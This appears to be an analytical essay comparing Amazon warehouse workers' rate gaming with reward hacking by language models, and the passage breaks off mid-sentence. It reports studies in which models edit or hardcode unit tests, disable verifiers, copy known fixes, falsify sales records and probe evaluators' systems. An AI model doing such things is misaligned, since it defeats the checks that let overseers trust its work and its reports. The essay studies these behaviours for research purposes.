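# Workplace metric gaming and AI reward hacking: where the comparison holds and where it fails

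## How warehouse rates and training rewards work

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score it is trained or tested on without doing the work the score stands for. Gaming the metric is the older human counterpart, in which employees judged by a number find ways to improve the number alone, as they often do. Both problems start from a proxy measure, which is something people score or reward in place of what they actually want, usually because what they want is slow or expensive to check.

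Amazon's scoring of warehouse workers is well documented. The company runs more than 1,000 warehouses in the United States, with over 740,000 workers, and tracks many of those workers scan by scan. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also rely on constant automatic scoring. They set a model tasks, score its attempts and adjust the model based on the scores. One might infer from this resemblance that if years of scoring have changed warehouse work in certain ways, training on a score will change AI systems in the same ways.

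### One shift, from badge scan to written warning

The fullest public account of Amazon's system is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff held 135 interviews and gathered more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers; Amazon produced 285 documents. In a published reply, Amazon called the report one-sided and pointed out that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its US workforce of more than 800,000. This objection has some force against claims about how most workers feel, but less against the account of how the measuring works, because much of that account rests on Amazon's own letters, screens and spreadsheets.

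The shift described here is a composite, because practice differs between buildings. The worker is in "Stow", the job of putting incoming goods into storage. At some sites the day's expected rate appears on the screen where workers scan their badges. Elsewhere managers write it on a whiteboard, announce it at the opening meeting or send it to the handheld scanners. A Canadian worker quoted in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* called the first scan of the day the "fast start" and described close monitoring from then until the first break. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), which draws on two years of ethnographic research with Amazon warehouse workers, notes that badges carry barcodes just as products do. Scan records therefore track workers as well as goods.

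The rate is the number of units that Amazon expects a worker to process in an hour, though workers and managers also use the word for the number the worker actually processes. In warehouses with robotic shelving, workers told the Senate HELP Committee of expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for stowing and up to 450 for picking, which means taking ordered items out of storage. For "SmartPac", a packing job in which workers load small items into a heat-sealing machine, they reported rates of up to 600, or one package every six seconds. Other stowers reported rates as low as 220, and three of the four pickers whose rates the committee staff listed reported 350. A worker's photograph of a warehouse whiteboard also shows the 600 rate, and a picker in Canada told PressProgress of hearing a rate of 450.

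Takt time is the average number of seconds between one scan and the next. The term comes from manufacturing, where it means the pace of production needed to keep up with demand. At some workstations, a timer restarts at every scan. One worker had to average seven seconds, and another had to average 13 or less over the whole shift, including his pauses to stretch, use the restroom or deal with a faulty machine.

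A screenshot from a manager's software shows one stowing job with both a target rate of 250 units an hour and a target takt time of 12 seconds. Twelve seconds an item comes to 300 items an hour, so the takt target is stricter if pauses count toward the average, as the worker with the 13-second limit described.

Workers receive feedback during the shift. A message on one packer's screen said she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour between 6 and 11 a.m., which ranked her 8th of 63 people in packing roles. At several sites, low-level managers must "audit" the slowest workers on every shift, and their software has them ask each one to state the expected rate and takt time from memory.

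Time off task is logged time between scans that exceeds a set allowance and that the worker must explain to a manager. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, Amazon said it started counting at five unplanned minutes between scans. By 2024 it was using two terms. "Unknown idle time" accrued while a worker was logged on but inactive, or once the worker had spent a total of 30 minutes logged off without a valid reason. "Time off task" applied only when a worker had more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift. Workers tend to call both "time off task".

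An Amazon disciplinary spreadsheet obtained by the Senate HELP Committee records one such gap. On December 22, 2023, an employee in a million-square-foot warehouse accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 and 12:10. The employee told a manager that several trips to the restroom had caused it. The manager excused 14 minutes for those trips, confirmed that the restroom had been open, and issued a first written warning for the remaining 34.

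Each week, Amazon compares the speed of each eligible worker with that of others who did the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest five percent. Workers are eligible if they spent at least five hours in the job that week and have worked at least 160 hours for the company overall. Repeated write-ups end in dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that few workers reach that point. The leaked Canadian documents describe a similar process, in which the third warning is the final written one and dismissal can follow. Automated systems first identify the workers, but people are still involved afterward, as the manager's 14-minute allowance shows in the case of idle time.

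The same leaked documents, which PressProgress published without Amazon Canada's comment, show that Amazon sets the expected rate at the level that 75 percent of workers meet or exceed. Under the five-percent rule, a worker who is slower than three quarters of the building but faster than the slowest five percent has missed the rate but faces no automatic write-up. In 2020 the rule applied only to those in the slowest five percent who were working at half the expected rate or less. The Senate staff could not establish whether that condition still applies. Workers cannot work out in advance exactly where the five-percent cutoff will fall, and without a condition like the one in 2020, some of them will always be below it, no matter how fast everyone works.

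The Senate HELP Committee reported that workers face discipline for missing the quota but receive no benefit for meeting it. Its own evidence includes exceptions. Some warehouses have held contests that reward speed with vending-machine coins or extra unpaid time off, in breach of Amazon's written policy on gifts, and many workstations offer games in which faster work brings faster progress. But these prizes are trivial compared with keeping a job. For most workers, the incentive is to stay safely above the quota, and a worker who is already there has little to gain from handling another fifty items.

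### Amazon's denial that it has quotas

Amazon rejects the word "quota", and in 2022 it called the idea that it had quotas a misconception. In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined the company about $5.9 million over two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. State law requires warehouse employers to give workers written notice of any quota and of the discipline for missing it, according to Insurance Journal's *California Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon $6M for Violating Warehouse Quotas Law* (2024). Amazon appealed. "The truth is, we don't have fixed quotas," its spokesperson told Fortune (2024), adding that the company judges individuals over a long period and relative to the whole site's performance. A month later, Amazon's position was that it uses peer comparisons and flexible expectations that allow for tenure and safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States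 on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024). After the Senate report, Amazon added that it asks only for what "the vast majority" of a site's team already achieves in a given week, with seasonal adjustments.

Amazon and the Senate staff disagree less than it seems. The staff conceded that the rates are not fixed, since they vary with the building, the season and the job, and called Amazon's denial semantic. The leaked 75-percent rule fits Amazon's description fairly well, because a target that three quarters of workers meet is one that most workers have shown they can reach. It fits less well with a picker's statement to PressProgress that often only one or two people hit the target. The numbers that trainers and managers give workers on the floor may be higher than the official threshold, but no public document shows whether they are.

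The label matters little for a comparison with AI training. Amazon counts scans, compares the count with an expected level, and attaches consequences to the result, and its spokespeople do not deny this. How that level is set matters more, because an expectation based on the team's output will rise if the whole team speeds up. This gives workers a reason to think about next month's target as well as today's.

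### One round of training on a coding task

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Suppose a language model has learned to write plausible programs from a large amount of text and code, and its developer wants it to write programs that work. The developer assembles thousands of programming tasks, each with unit tests, which are short automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The tests are the grader, the part of the setup that assigns the score.

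One task might be to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes, say, eight different programs. The training software runs all eight against the tests and gives a 1 to any program that passes every test and a 0 to the rest. If three pass, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. In one common form of the method the software then compares each attempt with that average:

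- a passing attempt gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625
- a failing attempt gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

The software then performs a gradient update, a small change to the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The update makes the attempts with positive values slightly more likely in future and the others slightly less likely. The software repeats this cycle with new batches of tasks, often many thousands of times. The result is a new policy, which is a changed mapping from tasks to the programs the model writes.

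Suppose one of the three passing programs never computes a median. The model had access to the file containing the tests, and its program checks whether the input is one of the five lists in that file and, if so, returns the stored answer. It would fail on any other list. The grader still gives it a 1, so its value is +0.625, the same as for the two programs that do compute the median, and the update favors all three equally. The training loop doesn't distinguish between them unless the developer adds a check that detects the difference.

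Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of danger from advanced AI, reviews the evidence on such behavior in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). He calls it almost tautological that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat, since training strengthens whatever scores well. As examples of such cheating, he reprints reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including a plan to "circumvent verify to always return true", which meant disabling the function that was supposed to check the answer.

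Developers also grade outputs with human ratings and with reward models, which are separate AI models that score outputs for qualities no simple test can capture. In 2026 OpenAI described a flaw in one of its reward models. The company wanted to give ChatGPT more personality and built the reward model to favor a "Nerdy" persona, but it unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and the habit spread across several versions. This case involved no plan to deceive anyone, so it complements the disabled checker example by showing that training can amplify a flaw in the score whether or not the model's reasoning mentions the flaw.

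### The measure and the thing it stands for

In both settings, a proxy measure stands in for a true objective, which is what the party who sets the measure, or another named party, actually wants. These parties can want different things, so it matters whose objective is meant. Amazon wants goods in the right places and on their way to customers quickly and cheaply, and it also states that safety is its top priority. A stower may want a steady wage and a back that is still healthy at fifty. The developer in the coding example wants programs that give correct answers on inputs outside the tests, and a later user of the model will probably also want readable code. Items scanned per hour and tests passed are evidence about only some of these wants.

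Such evidence tends to become less reliable once consequences depend on it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed an early version in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities start using it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

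If a warehouse counts scans but does nothing with the count, the people who scan many items are mostly people who put many items away properly, because they have no reason to scan in any other way. Once a low count brings a warning, workers have a reason to do whatever raises the count, including things that don't help ship an order. One worker described the practice to the Senate HELP Committee: "Shove stuff through even if it isn't supposed to go there." A misplaced item adds as much to the rate as a correctly placed one. Similarly, the median function with five stored answers gets a perfect score but is useless to anyone who needs a median.

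Gaming means raising a score in a way that the measure's designer did not intend and would not count as doing the work. Reward hacking is gaming by an AI system. Rogero attributes it to the same cause as other gaming. The scores used in machine learning only partly capture human aims, so a strategy can score well while missing the aim.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency and doesn't predict how fast or how far a measure will decay. That depends largely on how easily a person or a model can raise the score without advancing the objective. Hidden tests, for example, are harder to pass with stored answers than visible ones. Amazon tracks quality errors, such as scans of the wrong item, as well as the scan count, and disciplines workers who make too many, so rushing to raise the count is risky too. Additional measures narrow the gap between score and objective but rarely close it, because someone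 has to think of each omission and find a way to count it before it can enter the score.

### The argument from analogy

The argument for drawing lessons about AI from warehouses is usually given in three steps: both systems optimize a proxy, warehouses show what such optimization does, and so we should expect the same from AI training. The conclusion depends on a further assumption, which is step 3 in the full version below.

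1. Warehouses that discipline by rate and developers who train on a score both push behavior toward a proxy measure that omits part of the true objective. The question that tests this is what counts as gaming a measure, and whether a single definition can cover a worker with a trick for keeping the scanner busy and a model that stores test answers.
2. In warehouses, that push has had identifiable effects: effort drains away from whatever goes uncounted, and workers get hurt. Two questions bear on this. One is why effort should move in that way at all. The other is whether Amazon's own studies tie injuries to speed, which the company disputes.
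3. These effects arise from the gap between measure and objective, and do not depend on the fact that the ones under measurement are people. This has to survive several questions: what separates a worker who responds to an incentive from a model that training has altered, what to make of workers who refuse, quit or organize, and whether a model can do what a worker can when the target changes, namely remember the old one and hold back.
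4. Therefore AI developers should expect the same effects. How much practical use the conclusion has depends on a question about remedies, which is whether checking the work itself, in place of the score, helps in both settings for the same reasons.

"The same effects" has to be read loosely, since a language model has no back to injure. The defensible claim is that when a score leaves something out, pressure to raise the score will tend to damage some of what it leaves out, such as a worker's health or a program's correctness on its sixth list. On this reading the first two steps are fairly easy to accept, and most of the disagreement is about step 3. An analogy supports a prediction only to the extent that the features the two cases share are the ones that produced the result. Warehouses and training runs both have a score that leaves something out, but warehouses also have people who get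 tired, talk to one another, need the wage and know that they are being watched. Any of these might account for part of what happened there.

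## What counts as gaming a measure

A single definition of gaming can cover both a worker who keeps a scanner busy and a model that stores test answers, if it depends on what the measure's designer intended and would credit as the work rather than on what the worker or model had in mind. Under this definition, a score is gamed if the designer, shown exactly how it came about, would no longer count it.

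The question of credit is needed because good work can also be unforeseen. If a model sorts a list by a faster method than its developer knew of, the developer didn't intend the method but will gladly accept it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a model has gamed its task if its action scores highly and its developers or users did not intend it. Read literally, this definition would include the faster sort.

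Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) quotes the definition of cheating used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Under that definition, a model cheats if it goes outside the task's scope, or does something the rules forbid, "in order to achieve a goal through a shortcut" or a similar route. Applying this definition requires judging what the model was trying to do. A definition based on the designer's intentions does not, so it better suits the 2026 case of a reward model that favored goblins, where nobody found a plan.

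Four kinds of conduct can pull a score away from what the designer wanted:

- choosing easy tasks, so that every unit in the count is real but the total overstates what the person or model would do with an ordinary share of the work
- producing a false reading, by giving a measuring system that works as designed an input that misrepresents what happened
- interfering with the measuring system itself, for example by editing the tests or the record of results
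- meeting the measure sincerely at the cost of something unmeasured, such as a worker's back or a program's readability

Sincere work that has a hidden downside is not gaming. The measure's designer asked for that work and would give credit for it, even if they later regret asking.

### Hackable pairs of measures

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). It concerns a pair of reward functions, R₁ and R₂, which can stand for a proxy measure and a true objective. Π is the set of policies, or ways of behaving, that are open to the system. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under R₁, with later rewards counting for less, and J₂(π) is the same under R₂. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

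J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no two policies in Π fit this description, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so this pair of policies is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the problem disappears, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Roughly, an omission is harmless if the omitted things together are worth no more than any single thing the proxy counts.

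That comfort depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can also randomize freely among its actions, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, and so useless as a measure. The proof is simplest if the system can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither function is constant. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both. Changing the coin's weight gives mixes of these two with every score in between. Suppose another policy ties on the proxy with a mix that has a 40 percent chance of choosing the best policy, but ties on the true objective with a 60 percent mix. A 50 percent mix beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true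 objective, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the functions rank all policies identically.

So almost every proxy is hackable in principle. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a system is to find the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. The definition also depends only on results, not conduct. A stower who speeds up and injures her back has moved from π to π′ if the true objective includes her health, although she has gamed nothing. A trick that raises the rate and harms nobody doesn't satisfy the second inequality. Hackability in this sense covers sincere compliance as well as gaming, so evidence that a proxy is hackable can't show which of the two caused the harm.

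### What Amazon workers call tricks

Cheon and Erickson's study has the best catalog of warehouse gaming. In September 2020 Cheon began reading three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She read for two or three hours a week for a year, and later for at least 20 hours a week during two periods of about two months. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for 81 minutes on average. None was a manager, and 13 were in their twenties.

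She did all this from outside the buildings. Many of the workers she approached refused to talk, often because they suspected she worked for Amazon, and the researchers expect that the others kept some tricks to themselves. The study is good evidence of some of the tricks workers use and how they explain them, but it can't show how common the tricks are.

Workers call choosing easy tasks "cherry-picking". A picker whose assigned route is too spread out gets rid of it and waits for the system to offer a better one. The items the picker then scans are real, but a colleague has to walk the long route. In a milder version, which one worker called "pick and choose", the worker processes many small items early to build up a surplus that makes up for heavy ones later. If the worker does eventually handle the heavy items, this is closer to pacing than to gaming, because the total reflects both kinds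 of item.

Two other tricks produce false readings. In "virtual picking", a worker prints the barcodes for an item and its storage location and scans them in one place, so the system records a shelf visit that never happened. In the other, a stower who wants a few minutes' break asks a friend at a nearby station to come over and stow an item with the absent stower's scanner. The item goes into storage, but the system records the absent stower as working and counts no time off task.

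The trick with ten identical books is harder to classify. Stowers normally scan a book, shelve it and then scan the shelf. One stower does all the scans for ten copies in a row and then shelves them as a pile, which lowers his takt time, here the average time to scan and stow an item. Suppose the normal sequence takes 12 seconds a book, or 120 seconds for ten, and the batch takes 30 seconds of scanning and 30 of shelving. If the software counts the shelving time, his average falls to 6 seconds, and the gain is real because he has stowed the books in half the time. If it leaves out the shelving time, his average falls to 3 seconds, which makes him look twice as fast as he is. The worker believes he is fooling the system, but part of his improvement may come from a better way to stow books.

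None of these workers interfered with the measuring system itself, and they had no access to the software that computes the rate. Even the workers who reportedly used a fake-location app to clock in from elsewhere gave false input to a system that was otherwise working normally. Managers do have access to the records, and some interviewees accused them of misusing that access. Some conduct that the study lists as resistance, such as sitting on a case of bottled water in a workstation without chairs, isn't gaming because it breaks a rule without raising any score.

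Cheon and Erickson argue that the tricks largely serve management's interest in high rates, so Amazon is unlikely to eliminate them. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and described in 1979 how he and his colleagues made a game of beating their quotas, became absorbed in it, and so produced more for their employer. The argument fits the ten books well but fits cherry-picking badly. Cherry-picking raises the picker's recorded rate, but Amazon ships nothing extra, because someone still has to walk the scattered route, now after a delay. A manager who looks only at recorded rates may be content with that.

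### The same kinds of conduct in AI models

Language models do versions of all of this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight test settings, several of which resemble office jobs. In one, the model works in customer service and is told to send every customer a link to rate its performance. Some models sent the link less often to rude customers than to friendly ones, thereby cherry-picking their raters. In another, it is the last day of the quarter and the valid sales in the model's inbox don't add up to its quota. The model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague, which produces a false reading much as the borrowed scan does. All the leading models tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least.

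Models go further than the warehouse workers in interfering with the measure, largely because test designers often leave them able to do so. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to touch the tests. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass is a case of cheating. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79 percent of the cases where they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including programs that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it required. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but left the other methods open. Hiding the tests brought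 cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance. The kind of gaming that occurs therefore depends largely on access, in models as in warehouses.

In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, one model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Rogero reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

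A third family of cases involves looking up known answers. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the solutions are public. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor cut off access to the web and each project's later history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

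The model solved 87.1 percent of the tasks and looked up the fix in 63 percent of those successes, or about 55 tasks in every hundred. Blocking access to the answers reduced its successes by only 14 per hundred. If the runs are comparable, the model could probably have solved about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it looked up, which suggests that it often took the shortcut without needing it.

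Whether the lookup counts as gaming depends on whose objective it is judged against. A company that wants a bug fixed would be pleased if its programmer found a published fix in two minutes. The benchmark's designer wants to know whether the model can work out a fix, and wouldn't credit a copied one. Jain accepts this, and objects to open access only where it changes what the score measures.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts it as honest for a model to reproduce a fix it remembers from training, because the model already had that knowledge when the attempt began. This rule is sensible for judging conduct during the attempt, but a benchmark designer who wants to measure problem-solving has no more reason to credit a remembered fix than a downloaded one.

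Gui gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks in an environment with no network and no trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, and the searches clustered on the hardest tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which matched his list of suspect patterns only once, when it inspected installed software on a task where he considers that a normal part of the repair. He concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's findings on the same model a few months earlier. The test conditions may explain some of the difference. Jain's audit allowed web access, and his scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, suggest that effort settings matter.

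| Model and effort setting | Score with open access (%) | Score with answers sealed off (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
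| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |

### Rates, and whether capable models do it more

Published rates of reward hacking run from zero to 95 percent, and the task seems to matter at least as much as the model. Among Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of a set involving large projects with many files, but on 2.9 percent of a set of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of altered test. Rogero cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. A rate measured in one setting should not be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

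In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the independent researcher Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as searching logs, that always had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never took the shortcuts, while OpenAI's o3 took them in 11.8 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. When Thaman made the honest route longer and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 rates rose. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent. Sonnet's rose to 1.8 percent and Opus's to 1.2 percent, changes too small to mean much for either model alone.

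The studies disagree on whether more capable models game their tests more. Jain found that newer Claude models gamed their tests much more than older ones, but found no such increase among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but that among Claude models, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend, though every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases.

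*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives models 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The models can see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks the features in combination. Nearly every model passes the visible tests, so the researchers measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. The gap was larger for less capable models and tended to grow with program size.

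Part of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. On an impossible task, a model is counted only if its cheating succeeds, so the measure picks up more cheating from models that are better at it. AISI counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. In SpecBench, a weak model can build every feature in good faith, fail to make them work together, and end up with a large gap. Zhao and colleagues reply that the written specification already requires the features to work together, so a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests. But a gap then shows only that the program falls short of the specification, which can happen without gaming. Some of their cases are clearly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, but the average gap mixes such cases with honest failure in unknown proportions.

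AISI's count of attempts is the least distorted by skill, so its finding of no trend deserves some extra weight. But five models from two companies on one type of task are weak evidence for a general claim. On this evidence, I would not expect greater capability to eliminate the problem or to make it more frequent everywhere.

### Printed barcodes and skipped ladders

Scanning printed barcodes in one place is obviously gaming if the worker never fetches the items. But the worker who described the trick complained that without it pickers have to "keep making the same trips back and forth", which suggests that she does collect the items, in a more sensible order. In that case her item count is accurate, and any time she saves by walking less is a real saving.

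But the scan at the shelf also confirms that the item is where Amazon's inventory says it is, and another interviewee said that Amazon considers inventory mismatches its biggest issue. Whether a designer would credit the printed scan depends on whether they rely on it to check the shelves or care only about shipments. Using the printed scan is therefore gaming the location record, whether or not it is gaming the rate. Thaman made a similar distinction when an o3 model that had to search a large log for certain entries instead copied them from a file that the test designers had left nearby. He scored the answer as correct and separately recorded an exploit.

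Skipping the ladder is a different problem. Suppose a stower shelves 300 items an hour in a building with a target of 250. One item in ten belongs on a high shelf, and the safety rules require a ladder that takes 30 seconds to fetch and climb. Using it for 30 items adds 15 minutes to an hour's work, which lowers her pace to 240 an hour, below the target. So she stretches to reach the shelf instead.

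Under AISI's definition this would be cheating, because she used a forbidden shortcut to reach a goal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition would probably include it too, because the action is unintended and scores highly. Yet the item is on the right shelf and the scan is accurate. A manager who saw this might reprimand her for skipping the ladder, but would be unlikely to deduct the item from her count. She broke a safety rule to comply with a production target.

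Whether we call this gaming affects who has to change. If she is gaming the measure, the natural response is to watch her more closely. If the target leaves no time to use the ladder, whoever set it has in effect asked her to stretch, regardless of the safety manual. If a careful worker could comfortably meet the target, more of the responsibility would be hers.

The same question applies to the models that Zhong and colleagues tested. Their loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that satisfied a wrong test was obeying half of a contradictory order. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt no longer mentioned passing the tests. Telling them to stop and report any flawed test cut the rates to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent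 for o3. Merely forbidding the conduct may do less. In METR results that Rogero reprints, the rate of reward hacking was still 80 percent after a request not to cheat, and it was 95 percent after a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. A contradictory target does less harm if the worker or model has an acceptable way to say that the target can't be met.

If the ladder case is typical, much of the harm in warehouses may come from compliance. The worker most exposed to strain is the one who actually lifts 300 items an hour, and several of the tricks reduce that exposure. Stricter policing could therefore make matters worse, since a stower who can no longer rest for two minutes under cover of a friend's scan will spend those minutes lifting. Amazon's injury data are relevant to how large this effect is. The AI counterpart is a program that fails when a customer uses two features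 together, although the model built each feature honestly, one visible test at a time. An auditor who searches the model's work for cheating will find none.

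## Why effort moves away from what is not measured

The stower who skips the ladder saves time but strains her back, and her rate reflects only the time saved. Economists worked out decades ago how people in her position divide their effort. Their theory is the part of the warehouse comparison that applies most directly to AI, because researchers have since rewritten its equations with an AI system in place of the worker.

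### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and that paying for one changes the effort workers put into the others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they may drill basic skills and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a great many employers pay fixed wages, even though standard theory implied that they should pay for results wherever they can measure them.

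The model has a principal, who wants the work done, and an agent, who does it. In the simplest version the agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The principal sees only a noisy reading of t₁, and pays

wage = α × (reading of t₁) + β,

where α is the reward for each extra unit of measured output and β is a fixed sum. Effort has a personal cost to the agent, C(t₁, t₂), which eventually rises more and more steeply. The agent increases t₁ until one more unit would cost as much as α pays. Nothing pays for t₂, but Holmstrom and Milgrom do not assume that it falls to zero. People often like to do some work without a reward, so the agent keeps going until a little more of the second task would become a burden.

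How the tasks affect each other depends on the agent's costs. If an extra hour on basic skills leaves a teacher more tired, the next hour on creative thinking costs her more, and the tasks are substitutes. Raising α then increases t₁ and reduces t₂. If work on one task makes the other easier, they are complements, and raising α increases both. The principal's best choice of α, provided both tasks get some effort, is

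α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ shows how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of the other, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

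Suppose the agent is indifferent to risk, so that r is zero and the denominator is 1, and each extra unit of either task is worth 10 to the principal. The best reward is 15 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5, 5 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. So when the tasks are substitutes, a strong reward on the measured task can leave the principal worse off than a weak one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home renovation. The owner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Both kinds of work are equally tiring. For a fixed fee, the contractor willingly works a certain number of hours and divides them as the owner asks, having no reason to prefer either kind. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail reduces the contractor's bonus, so the contractor stops attending to detail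 and the job becomes worthless. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes, and when they aren't, a small bonus does only a little damage.

An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is better to give the tasks that are hard to measure to one worker and those that are easy to measure to another, and to offer strong rewards only to the second. They concede that this may be impossible where a worker can always go faster by being less careful. For example, a stower who can work faster by taking less care of her back can't hand that care over to a colleague.

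### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this work to AI by treating a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior, as a kind of contract. An ideal contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because lawyers fail to foresee some contingencies and courts can't verify some terms. Similarly, AI developers overlook some side effects, and no known training method can score certain qualities. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, as incomplete contracts are.

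They draw the same practical lesson as Holmstrom and Milgrom. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. It may therefore be better to reward speed less than the developer could, and sometimes to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

They also identify a difference between people and robots. Suppose a contract pays a person for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The person walks around the vase, because law, custom and the prospect of embarrassment fill the gap in the contract. A robot with the equivalent reward function has no reason to avoid it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the person, unlike the robot, puts some effort into the unmeasured task even without being paid for it. Today's language models are somewhere in between,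 since they learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone scores them on tasks.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the analogy into a formal result for AI. They make four basic assumptions:

- the quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity
- the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has
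- the system's behavior responds to the evaluation
- the system has a limited total amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions

They then assume that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. If w is the weight the principal gives to a quality and r is now its weight in the score, the system's effective weights are

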